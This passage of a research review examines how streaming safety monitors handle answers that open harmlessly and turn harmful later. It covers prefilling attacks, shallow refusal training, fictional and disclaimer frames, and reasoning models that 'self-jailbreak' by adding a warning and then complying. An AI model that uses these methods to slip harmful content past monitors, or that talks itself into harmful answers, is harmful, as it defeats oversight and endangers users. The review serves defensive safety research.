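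They cut the answers at punctuation marks and stored prefixes of different lengths. The cuts are spread throughout safe answers, but in unsafe answers they cluster around the first sentence with evidence of harm, so that the monitor gets many examples from just before and just after the answer turns harmful. Each example is labelled with what the answer is doing, how strong the evidence of harm is, which kinds of harm are involved, and an overall verdict.

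StreamSafe's answers include the model's reasoning, and evidence of harm seems to appear later in them than in the other benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used. Qwen3Guard-Stream had flagged 37% of the unsafe answers after two chunks of text (around 20 tokens), 76% after four and 91% after six. GPT-5.5 had flagged 31%, 67% and 89% at the same points. If these guards were responding mainly to the text, much of the recognisable evidence appeared in the third and fourth chunks. StreamSafe therefore seems to test harmless openings of only a few dozen tokens.

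SentGuard appears to have a large advantage on StreamSafe. It has a 90.5% detection rate within two chunks and a 7.41% false-alarm rate. If these figures are simple averages over the five benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, its scores on the other four imply a detection rate of about 90% and a false-alarm rate of about 5% on StreamSafe. Its detection rate after two chunks would then be 53 percentage points higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream's, compared with an average lead of 13 points on the other four benchmarks.

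Some of this lead must reflect training on data of the same kind, and some of the early alarms may again be premature.

### Agents that go wrong partway through

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching for a hotel, checking its address and making a booking. The record of such a run, called a *trajectory*, can also start safely and go wrong later. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 trajectories, averaging 24 steps, with no attacker involved. In 430 of them, the agent makes a dangerous mistake, such as sending a payment without confirming the recipient.

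The researchers, from Baidu and Beijing Institute of Technology, generated most of the trajectories with language models. They first produced safe runs, then altered one to three points in some of them to introduce risky actions. Three people reviewed 1,147 candidates, and the researchers kept only those all three accepted. Another 60 trajectories are reconstructions based on audits of office agents at a company.

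In the main test, a model classifies a complete trajectory as safe or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with an F1 of 80.34 out of 100, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. In the prefix test, each unsafe trajectory stops just after its first risky action, and the safe examples are 400 prefixes of safe trajectories. GPT-5.5 scored highest on this test, with 64.43.

These two best scores come from different models and from test sets with different proportions of unsafe runs. A fairer comparison follows the same model from one test to the other. The published accuracy and F1 scores are enough to calculate how many unsafe runs each model caught and how many safe ones it flagged:

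| | Complete trajectories | Prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, average F1 | 80.3 | 64.4 |
| Unsafe runs caught (calculated) | 88% | 40% |
| Safe runs flagged (calculated) | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5, average F1 | 72.4 | 64.4 |
| Unsafe runs caught (calculated) | 86% | 45% |
| Safe runs flagged (calculated) | 40% | 13% |

Both models caught about half as many unsafe runs when they were given only the prefixes. They also raised far fewer false alarms, so part of the drop is because they labeled fewer runs unsafe overall. A lower threshold for labeling a run unsafe might recover some of the missed cases.

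The safe steps at the start are only one possible reason for the misses. Another is that the prefix includes only the first risky step, while a complete trajectory shows the consequences of a mistake and often contains further mistakes. Risky runs in HINTBench have 2.3 risky steps on average. Wang and colleagues don't test the same action without the safe steps before it, or check whether the models would catch it a few steps later. The prefix test does measure how hard it is to recognise harm immediately after the onset, when a streaming monitor needs to flag it.

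Even with the complete record, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 59 out of 100 at finding the risky steps. Answers within three steps of the right one counted as correct. People scored 90 on the same task.

Wang and colleagues tested models including Baidu's general-purpose ERNIE-5, and did not present a monitor of their own. ERNIE-5 scored 73.4 on complete trajectories and 64.2 on prefixes, close to the best prefix result. Specialised guards did worse. Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, labelled almost every prefix safe. The researchers used the guards' standard instructions, which were not written for this task.

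### Requests that the model would actually answer

Most safety benchmarks include many requests that a well-trained model would refuse. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether monitors are equally good at catching harmful requests that the model would answer. The monitors judged requests before any answer existed, so the results are only indirectly relevant to harmless openings, because many monitors that judge answers also consider the request, and some may rely on it heavily.

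Karne, at Columbia University, took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Language models and human annotators checked that all three versions had the same aim. Karne then collected eight responses to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT and counted the model as complying if at least one response did. It complied with 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

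The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more mildly. For 297 of these, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judged against the original request. The milder wording therefore still led to harmful answers for most of these requests.

Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests. The table compares the monitors on the indirect wording. Its last column counts how many of the 344 requests had a wording that the monitor did not flag and the model answered.

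| Monitor | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that the model would have refused anyway than of the others. Combining all seven monitors while keeping total false alarms at 1% left 184 requests undetected, more than the best single monitor missed. The monitors tend to miss the same requests, so using several adds little.

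This seems to happen because the monitors treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's internal activations differ between indirect and blunt versions of a request, then added the average difference while the guard processed an indirect request. With the text unchanged, the share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a difference calculated from harmless requests alone had nearly the same effect.

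Karne presents a training method rather than a rival monitor. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of harmful requests raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24% to 98%, but increased false alarms on harmless text. When the training data also included harmless requests in several wordings, the model caught 89%.

These results are a reason to check which requests are used to test monitors that score answers. The model complied with only 60 of the original 647 requests, before any rewording. A benchmark that pairs requests like the original ones with harmful answers may give a monitor a strong clue that is often missing when a real model complies.

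The wording of the answer could matter in the same way, although Karne did not test this. SingStreamBench adds a disclaimer or background but leaves the harmful text in its original words, so a monitor might score high on it and still miss a payload worded as mildly as the opening before it.

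## How much does prefilling add?

*Prefilling* means supplying the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Anthropic's developer guide *Prefill Claude’s response* recommended it for enforcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Prefilling works because the model computes the next token the same way regardless of who wrote the earlier ones.

A prefilled opening $b$ can affect both the model and the monitor. For a request $x$, the chance that harm reaches the user is

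$$P(\text{harm reaches user} \mid x, b) = P(\text{payload} \mid x, b)\cdot P(\text{no timely alarm} \mid x, b, \text{payload}).$$

The first factor depends on the model and the second on the monitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model writes a payload in 2% of attempts and the monitor misses 10% of payloads. Harm then gets through in 0.2% of attempts. If prefilling raises the first factor to 90%, harm gets through the same monitor in 9% of attempts, 45 times as often. An attack's success rate against a model without a monitor measures only the first factor.

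The second factor is the same whether the caller or the model wrote the opening, because a guard model reads the same text and a probe reads the same activations in both cases. Prefilling gives the caller full control over the opening's length and wording, but the company knows which tokens the caller supplied and can leave them out of the decision rule. In the earlier example, a running mean needed 1,013 payload tokens to recover from a 900-token opening. If the caller had supplied that opening and the average started at the first token the model generated, one payload token would be enough.

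### Safety training and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of how prefilling affects a model. It compares chat models with the base models they were built from, which had no safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases, and a Gemma chat model began 96.7% with a single refusal phrase.

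Qi and colleagues then began the base models' answers with refusal phrases. Without these phrases, the Llama base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully and the Gemma base model 85.4%. With them, the rates fell to 2–16% for Llama and 1–14% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe mostly by changing its first few tokens.

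To check whether real safety training does this, they took harmful answers from another model and measured, at each position $k$, how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when each possible next token has the same probability under both models. It was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of the harmful answers, the share of harmful results rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

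They trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers rarely begin one harmfully and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers it wrote itself. Once these start with refusals, training hardly ever penalises what the model would write after a harmful start.

The prefilled text in this test came from harmful answers, so the model only had to continue them. A harmless opening also takes the model past the point where it would usually refuse, but the model still has to write the first harmful token itself. The effect of a harmless opening could therefore be smaller, and the 50% figure doesn't apply to it.

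### Attempts to make refusal last longer

Later papers explain the concentration in early tokens more generally. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to the structure of the training loss. An early token influences every later prediction, so the parameters behind it receive corrections from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term. The argument applies to both supervised training and common preference-learning methods.

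*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that a fixed number of training steps changes a model's predictions mainly near the start, if the first step leaves predictions at late positions close to the base model's. The base model tends to continue whatever text it has. Because this tendency survives the first step at late positions, the next correction there is also small, and the same argument applies to later steps. The paper suggests breaking the tendency at arbitrarily late positions.

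Qi and colleagues had already proposed a similar method, training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead changes the order of the training examples. It measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 with standard preference training to 9.0 with the new order, and the models also resisted prefilling better. The measurements stop at position 128, but many stories and lesson plans are longer.

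*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the safety decision at the start of the answer but makes it explicit. The model first writes an assessment and a decision, and the decision controls the reply. When the developers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. A company using this design would have to stop callers from prefilling that part of the answer.

### Any-Depth Alignment

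Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested how far into a harmful answer models still refuse. They fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled other models with the first $d$ tokens of these answers and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. On AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, 25 prefilled tokens cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10% in models without added protection. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often, but still less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens.

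Their remedy relies on the short header that chat software places before each turn. The header of the assistant's turn marks where the model's answer begins, and in safety training, refusals nearly always come directly after it. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspected that the header's tokens prompt the model to assess the conversation so far, and that they would still do so if inserted again in the middle of an answer.

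The researchers used 20,000 benign and 10,000 harmful conversations. They cut the answers at 500 tokens and recorded the model's activations every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples. At each of these points, they recorded activations at both the last written token and a newly inserted header. A linear classifier trained on the header activations was right more than 99.5% of the time on new conversations. The same kind of classifier trained on the last written token did considerably worse in every model family they tested.

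In two-dimensional plots of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the harmful and benign states at the last written token became more mixed as the answer grew longer, while those at the header moved apart. Such plots discard most of the information in the activations, so they make the last token look less informative than it is. SingProbe and the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also read ordinary answer tokens, and both rank harmful ones well. But a simple classifier that reads only the last token would probably do poorly.

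Zhang and colleagues built two defences on this result. Both pause at intervals and make a temporary copy of the answer with the header added. The *rethinking* version lets the model write up to 20 more tokens in the copy and stops the real answer if they contain a refusal. The *linear probe* version classifies the activations at the header without writing any more tokens. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful prefilled tokens, along with false alarms on XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous.

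| Defence | Harmful cases refused or flagged (average of four collections, calculated) | XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Training on recovery from harmful starts | 55.6% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 97.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 93.4% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 98.0% | 8.6% |
| Header, rethinking | 87.2% | 6.2% |
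| Header, linear probe | 99.9% | 0.4% |

In the first two rows, the last column counts the model's own refusals. In the others it counts alarms.

Prefilling 500 tokens of harmful text almost eliminated Gemma's refusals, but two ordinary guard models flagged 93% and 98% of the cases. The prefilled text makes the model more likely to continue, but it also gives a monitor 500 tokens of evidence. A harmless opening wouldn't provide that evidence, so these detection rates can't be carried over to delayed-payload attacks.

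The linear probe caught close to 100% of cases at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, in every model Zhang and colleagues tested. With 100 prefilled tokens, it still caught over 99% after the model had gone through a further 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction training. Training on recovery was much more fragile, and 50 steps of the same instruction training cut the refusal rate from 90% to 10% at that depth.

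The probe is also fast. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, because it reuses computations the writing model has already stored. A separate guard that reads the whole text needs nearly 500 milliseconds at 10,000 tokens. The rethinking version takes more work because it generates up to 20 extra tokens per check. That adds as much as 20% to the writing with a check every 100 tokens, and as much as 80% with a check every 25. But it works without access to activations, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% even after 500 prefilled tokens. In either version, if the payload starts just after a check, the user can see up to a full interval of it before the next one.

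The main experiments don't rule out the prompt shortcut, because they pair openly harmful requests with harmful text and use benign requests to count false alarms. The low false-alarm rate on XSTest shows that sensitive words alone don't trigger the probe, but matched pairs would be a better test. The training set also sorts whole conversations into harmful and benign, so the probe may have learned to fire during an answer's harmless opening because the request was harmful.

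### Checks before the answer starts

Prefilling doesn't affect a filter that reads only the user's message. If the filter misses a harmful request, the next protection is normally the model's refusal, which prefilling weakens. A check of the model's activations just before it starts writing does take the prefilled text into account, but the model hasn't written the payload yet, and its activations may resemble those of a model in the middle of an ordinary, helpful answer.

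Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, reported a striking example. AlphaSteer is a defence that pushes a model's activations towards refusal while leaving ordinary requests alone. It changes an activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \lambda \tilde{\Delta} \hat{P} h,$$

where $\hat{P}$ removes the directions that ordinary requests use, $\tilde{\Delta}$ turns what remains into a push towards refusal, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. For an ordinary request, $\hat{P}h$ is close to zero and almost nothing happens. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Mitra's figures put attack success under AlphaSteer at 0% for three kinds of attack and at 50% for prefilling.

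These figures are no longer usable. In a note dated November 2026, Mitra says that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results, including the 50% blind spot, unsupported. The only exception is the theoretical argument that a defence which acts when activations look unlike a benign reference can't react to an attack whose activations look like the reference, whether it checks once or at every token. This is true almost by definition. Whether prefilling produces such activations has to be tested by experiment, and Mitra's results on that question are among those the note describes as unsupported.

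To solve this, Mitra proposed a *response-time probe*, which averages the model's activations over the first five tokens it writes after the prefilled text and stops the answer if they look harmful. The same note applies to its reported success. Waiting until the model has begun to write is still reasonable, because the probe can then read the direction the model has taken. But the probe reads only five tokens, so if the payload begins later, the probe can only predict it from the harmless words before it.

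*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) provides independent support for checking an answer during writing. While the original model writes the answer, a safety-enhanced version checks the text so far at a random 20% of the steps. This worked much better than a single check after the answer was complete, and it worked best at the moment harmful content appeared. For late payloads, this favours checking until the end of the answer.

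### Signals that develop while the model writes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, tracked models' activations during successful jailbreaks. At the end of the request, the activations often overlapped with those for benign requests, but they drifted towards those for harmful requests as the model wrote. Llama-2-7B wrote more than 37 tokens before crossing the danger threshold, while Vicuna-7B crossed it almost immediately.

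TrajGuard turns this drift into a monitor. Liu and colleagues first recorded activations for 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions in the eight layers where jailbreaks stood out most. For each new token $t$ and layer $l$, the monitor computes

$$r_{l,t} = d^{\text{benign}}_{l,t} - d^{\text{harmful}}_{l,t},$$

the distance to the centre of the benign group minus the distance to the centre of the harmful group, with both distances adjusted for the group's spread. It averages the result over eight tokens after dropping extreme values, then over the layers, and smooths the outcome with an exponential moving average. When the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, writing pauses and a language model judges the request and the text so far. If the judge finds them safe, the score resets and writing resumes.

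Across 12 jailbreaks, TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 52–75%, depending on the model, to 2–10%. Without its judge, TrajGuard wrongly stopped an additional 18.4% of benign cases, compared with 1.0% for the full system. Qwen3Guard, which read only the requests in this comparison, reduced attack success to 7–9%, so most of the improvement on these attacks was possible without reading the answers.

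TrajGuard intervened after about 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but only after about 86 for one that places the request inside nested stories. The harm may have come later in the stories, or the stories may have slowed the monitor down. Liu and colleagues don't compare when the monitor intervened with when the harm began, so we can't tell which. None of the 12 attacks used prefilling.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured something closer to willingness to refuse. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Park and colleagues averaged the highest of these scores among words typical of compliance and subtracted the same average for words typical of refusal:

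$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t).$$

A negative $S_t$ means that refusal words lead. This margin was tracked in four models under three kinds of attack, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. It usually turned negative early in failed attacks, and late or never in successful ones. The average margin over the first five tokens ranked successful attacks above failed ones with an AUC of 0.771.

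A simple stopping rule based on this timing cut the overall success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect varied by type of attack. The published results, averaged over the four models, show success falling from 57.9% to 3.3% for nested fiction and from 43.8% to 18.8% for optimised suffixes, which are strings that a search program appends to a request. Success stayed at 17.1% for attacks that build up context over several messages. The rule raised no false alarms on plain benign requests, but that result doesn't cover harmless requests for fiction.

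Park and colleagues did not test prefilling either, and it would probably change what their margin means. After a harmless prefilled opening, the model may continue a story for several hundred tokens with nothing to make words of compliance or refusal more likely. It would then comply or refuse only near the payload, long after a five-token window has ended.

### Prefilling a harmless opening

No published study appears to validly measure how a streaming monitor reacts when a caller prefills a harmless opening. The closest is one of Mitra's disowned experiments, which prefilled a benign preamble longer than the probe's five-token window. On Mistral, the probe stopped none of the attacks. On Llama, it stopped all of them but also every benign answer, so it was apparently reacting to the preamble's style. Even with sound code, the experiment would have tested a fixed-window probe, not a monitor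 that follows the whole answer.

Tier 3 of SingStreamBench uses text with added background and disclaimers. For the monitor, this text is equivalent to a prefilled opening followed by a payload. But the Sing Team published no separate results for the tier, and because the text already includes the harmful part, the benchmark can't show whether a model would have continued the opening harmfully.

One experiment could measure both factors. Researchers would prefill harmless openings of several lengths, let the model continue, and record how often a payload appears and how many of its tokens the model writes before the monitor flags it. Running the same monitor on each payload alone would show whether the opening had made the monitor less sensitive. Until someone does this, the large prefilling effects reported in the literature are evidence about refusal, and they come mostly from prefilled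 text that already agreed to the request or was itself harmful.

### Who can prefill an answer

A company that runs a model on its own servers can reject requests that contain the start of an answer. Anthropic appears to do so for its recent models. According to release notes from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefilling on any of the services the notes cover. Developers have posted error messages consistent with this. *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a thread on Google's developer forum, includes one from June 2026, and a Databricks customer, cormierjohn, reports the same message for Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*.

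Anthropic's older guide offered prefilling only when extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, was off. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that thinking is always on in that model, so the old rule would exclude prefilling there too.

Other services have allowed prefilling. LiteLLM is software that connects programs to many providers, and its documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek's chat model as accepting a prefilled start. The page's sample response dates from August 2024, so DeepSeek's current rules may differ. Support varies by model as well as by provider, so LiteLLM lets developers check whether a given model accepts prefilling.

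Developers of open-weight models can't enforce such a rule once people have downloaded the weights, because whoever runs the model controls its input and can start the assistant's reply with any text. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports that prefilling was consistently effective against all the major current open-weight models. A company that hosts one of these models can still block prefilling for its own customers and run a monitor alongside the model. But users who run the model on their own computers can remove the monitor, including the checks in *Any-Depth Alignment*, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The protection then has to be in the weights, where further training can undo it.

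Blocking prefilling also leaves another route to a harmless opening, because a user can simply ask the model to write one.

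## How much do role-play, teaching frames and disclaimers add?

An attacker can get a model to write a harmless opening by asking for a kind of text that normally has one, such as a story, a lesson or a security report. Such a frame can help an attack by making the model more willing to write the payload, by lengthening the harmless opening, or by changing how the payload reads, for example from a numbered list of steps to a character's speech.

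The model's willingness to comply affects the chance that it writes a payload at all. The length of the answer and the way the monitor reads it affect the chance that the monitor raises the alarm too late or not at all. Safety training can reduce willingness, a better decision rule can cancel the effect of length, and a monitor that misreads fiction needs different training data.

### Willingness

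Most of the evidence on frames concerns models' willingness to answer. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Into the Gray Zone* that background material from a professional field makes models more likely to answer harmful requests in that field. Park and colleagues' success rate for nested fiction without their stopping rule also measures only willingness. Frames may work partly by getting the model past the first few tokens, where refusals are concentrated.

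Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, describe the change in willingness with a simple formula. They treat a request as a goal plus a framing $F$. The goal sets a task $T$, which has rewards $r_T$ and penalties $b_T$ on several considerations, such as usefulness and harm. The framing sets the weight $\omega(F)$ of each consideration, and the model complies when the weighted total exceeds a threshold $U$:

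$$\omega(F)^\top (r_T - b_T) > U.$$

Suppose a task scores $+2$ for usefulness and $-5$ for harm, and the threshold is 0. With equal weights of 1, the total is $-3$, so the model refuses. If a story raises the weight on usefulness to 1.5 and lowers the weight on harm to 0.4, the total becomes $+1$ and the model complies, although the task hasn't changed. The formula comes from research on human attitudes. It motivates Farzam and colleagues' detection method, but it isn't a measurement of how any model decides.

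### Separating the goal from the frame

The detection method is meant to find the frame in the model's activations. Farzam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite known jailbreaks and harmless requests in two ways, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. Adding the goals without any framing brought the total to 6,269 requests. Some of these put harmless goals in the same kinds of story or professional setting as the harmful ones.

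A small network then turns the activations at one layer of a model into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Its training loss has three main parts. The first pulls together the goal vectors of requests that share a goal, and the framing vectors of requests that share a framing. The second penalises overlap between the two vectors. The third trains the network to keep enough information in the two vectors to rebuild the original activations.

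The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. Farzam and colleagues collected framing vectors from about 1,200 harmless requests and rescaled them so that ordinary variation counts equally in every direction. They then found the main directions, which account for 80% of the variation. For a new request with the rescaled vector $z_f$, the score is the squared length of whatever those directions leave unexplained:

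$$s(x) = \lVert z_f(x) - PP^\top z_f(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $PP^\top$ keeps only the part of the vector along the main directions. FrameShield flags a request whose score is above the 95th percentile for harmless ones.

Farzam and colleagues tested two versions of the detector on eight models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. One version reads the last layer, and the other reads the layer that best separated harmful from harmless requests in a small calibration set. They compared both with JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations. In another test, they built the reference from some categories of goal and tested on others.

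| Detector | Average accuracy (calculated) | Range over eight models | Average accuracy on new categories of goal (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 0.67 | 0.59–0.75 | not reported |
| FrameShield, last layer | 0.73 | 0.58–0.82 | 0.72 |
| FrameShield, selected layer | 0.81 | 0.74–0.94 | 0.74 |

The selected-layer version is clearly better than JBShield, but it loses much of its lead over the last-layer version on new kinds of goal. On Qwen2.5-7B, where it did best, its accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65. A change of goal should barely affect the accuracy of a method that relies only on the frame.

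The two vectors are only partly separate. For Llama-3-8B, the framing accounts for 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and the goal accounts for 18%. Farzam and colleagues allow some overlap on purpose, because removing all of it could also remove signals that help detection. The overlap may explain how FrameShield works at all on these data, since a vector that described only the frame would give the same score to a harmless and a harmful request that share a frame. Some of the accuracy probably comes from traces of the goal in the framing vector.

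FrameShield checks requests, so its results don't show how a frame affects a monitor that reads answers. Accuracy also counts missed attacks and false alarms together, so it doesn't show how many harmless stories and lessons the detector would block.

### Warnings that models write themselves

A model can also supply a frame that the user didn't ask for. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They divided each piece of reasoning into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. One model judged whether the reasoning had named the risk, and another judged whether the final answer was harmful.

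In most failures, the model had recognised the danger and then talked itself into answering. Mao and colleagues call this *self-jailbreak*. It accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers in their main analysis and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. They sorted the cases by how the model justified answering:

| Justification | Share of self-jailbreak cases, five models |
|---|---|
| A warning is enough to make the answer acceptable | 57–59% |
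| The user's purpose is probably benign, for example educational | 37–41% |
| Confused or contradictory logic | 2–5% |

For DeepSeek-R1, the two sets of figures together imply that about 53% of all unsafe answers came from reasoning of the first kind. A language model assigned the labels, but they correlated fairly well with those of two human experts (0.83 and 0.85).

These percentages measure willingness. They don't show whether the warning came before or after the harmful text, or how long the warning was, so they aren't the share of answers with a benign opening. They do suggest that reasoning models often fail by giving a disclaimer and then a payload, even when the request doesn't ask for a disclaimer. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) offers similar evidence for ordinary answers. Among the 933 unsafe answers it examines, the most common type presented usable harmful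 material as history or education. Answers that refused and then helped were also frequent, while plain compliance without a disclaimer was rarer.

Mao and colleagues also tried to correct the step where the model's reasoning goes wrong. They kept the part that identifies the risk, had the model rewrite the analysis and the decision, and trained it on the result. Qwen3-32B's share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 3.2%, and its average score on mathematics, science and programming tests fell by less than one point.

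### Performative safety in HarmThoughts

In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied similar failures sentence by sentence. They collected 1,018 reasoning traces, containing 56,931 sentences, in which four open-weight models moved towards a harmful answer. Each sentence has one of 16 labels for its role in the reasoning. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set using those as examples. One of the labels, *performative safety*, means a disclaimer or warning from a model that provides the harmful content anyway.

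Performative warnings account for 678 sentences, or 1.19%. Another 660 sentences recast the request as hypothetical, educational or fictional, 780 assume a benign motive, and 406 adopt a persona. These shares can't be compared directly with the 57% in the self-jailbreak study, because the two studies count different things. The traces average 56 sentences, so if 57% of them contained exactly one performative warning, such warnings would make up about 1% of all sentences, close to the 1.19% that Kakkar and colleagues found.

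They also looked at the five sentences before the model first began carrying out the harmful task in each trace. In 70% of the traces that reached this point, none of the five expressed caution or justified going ahead. A monitor looking for a caveat followed by a change of direction would therefore get no cue in most of these traces. However, the figures describe only reasoning, and a model may add a disclaimer to its final answer that does not appear in its reasoning.

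The labels in HarmThoughts depend on what comes later. A warning that an activity is illegal counts as genuine caution if a refusal follows, and as performative safety if harmful help follows. A streaming monitor that has reached only the warning can't tell the two apart by the wording, so if it were trained on these labels it would have to predict what comes next. Onset labels avoid this problem because they mark the warning as safe in both cases.

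### Why the payload stays harmful after a warning

A warning doesn't change an answer's label, because a reader can skip a sentence about legal penalties and still follow the procedure. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark of 37,660 requests and answers. If a text breaks the benchmark's safety policy, so does a faithful translation, paraphrase or encoding of it. The label depends on how the answer treats the material throughout, so an opening caution isn't enough to make it safe. An answer that handles such material can still be safe if it is clearly criticism, risk analysis or moderation and doesn't make the material more usable.

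Monitors can still learn to trust warnings, because most answers that contain them are safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and complies with 100. If 80% of the refusals and 57% of the harmful answers contain a warning, 777 answers have one, and 57 of these (7%) are harmful. Of the 223 answers without a warning, 43 (19%) are harmful. A monitor that has seen only the opening would therefore be right to treat a warning as weak evidence of safety. It would be wrong to keep doing so once the harmful procedure has appeared, because the procedure itself shows that the answer is harmful.

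*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested for this mistake by adding an apology to the start of answers to 576 safety-related requests and changing nothing else. Eleven language models, acting as judges, then compared each answer with and without the apology. Since the harmful content was the same, they should have called every pair a tie.

Nine of the eleven judges preferred the version with the apology. Their margins (the share of pairs the apology won minus the share it lost) ranged from 39 percentage points for Mistral Large to 97 for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points. The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points in that test, so the apology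 had the most influence when the answers differed little in other ways.

This experiment measures how an opening changes the way judges read otherwise unchanged text, which few studies of frames do. But the judges were general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024, and they compared complete answers in pairs. A streaming monitor scores one unfinished answer on an absolute scale, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to it. The result still justifies testing a monitor on the same payload with and without a caveat, especially as refusal wording has also caused errors in dedicated guards.

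### What suspicion of frames would cost

Caveats and stories can hide a payload, but a great deal of legitimate work also needs them, which is an objection to companies treating the frames themselves as suspect. Crime novels portray criminals, chemistry teachers explain which mixtures are dangerous, and safety manuals are full of warnings. Hung and colleagues make the same point about security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities, pharmacologists who refer to controlled substances and biosecurity experts who need the literature on pathogens.

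FrameShield's threshold would flag about 5% of harmless requests like those in its reference set, which would affect many of these users. Suppose one framed request in 1,000 is harmful and a detector with this threshold catches 90% of the harmful ones. Among 100,000 framed requests, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, or about 55 legitimate requests for every harmful one. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and a company that saw a higher proportion of attacks would get a better ratio. But the threshold would still be hard to justify for a service that writers and teachers use every day.

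Some evidence suggests that existing monitors already react to frames. Yang and colleagues ran seven automated judges on answers to disguised requests. No judge had both the highest catch rate and the lowest false-alarm rate, and one judge flagged nearly all the safe answers under some role-based disguises. But those answers were responses to risky requests, and a company might accept losing many of them. The results don't show how often a monitor would interrupt an ordinary novelist.

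The dataset that Farzam and colleagues built places harmless goals in the frames that jailbreaks use, so it could help to measure how often a monitor wrongly blocks harmless answers. A monitor that reads the content should pass those answers and stop harmful ones in the same frames. This is usually possible in fiction, because a scene can convey that a character is making a poison without giving quantities that work. It is harder in security work, because a tester with permission to attack a system may need exactly the code that a criminal wants, and neither the frame nor the payload shows who is asking.

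### The missing test of length

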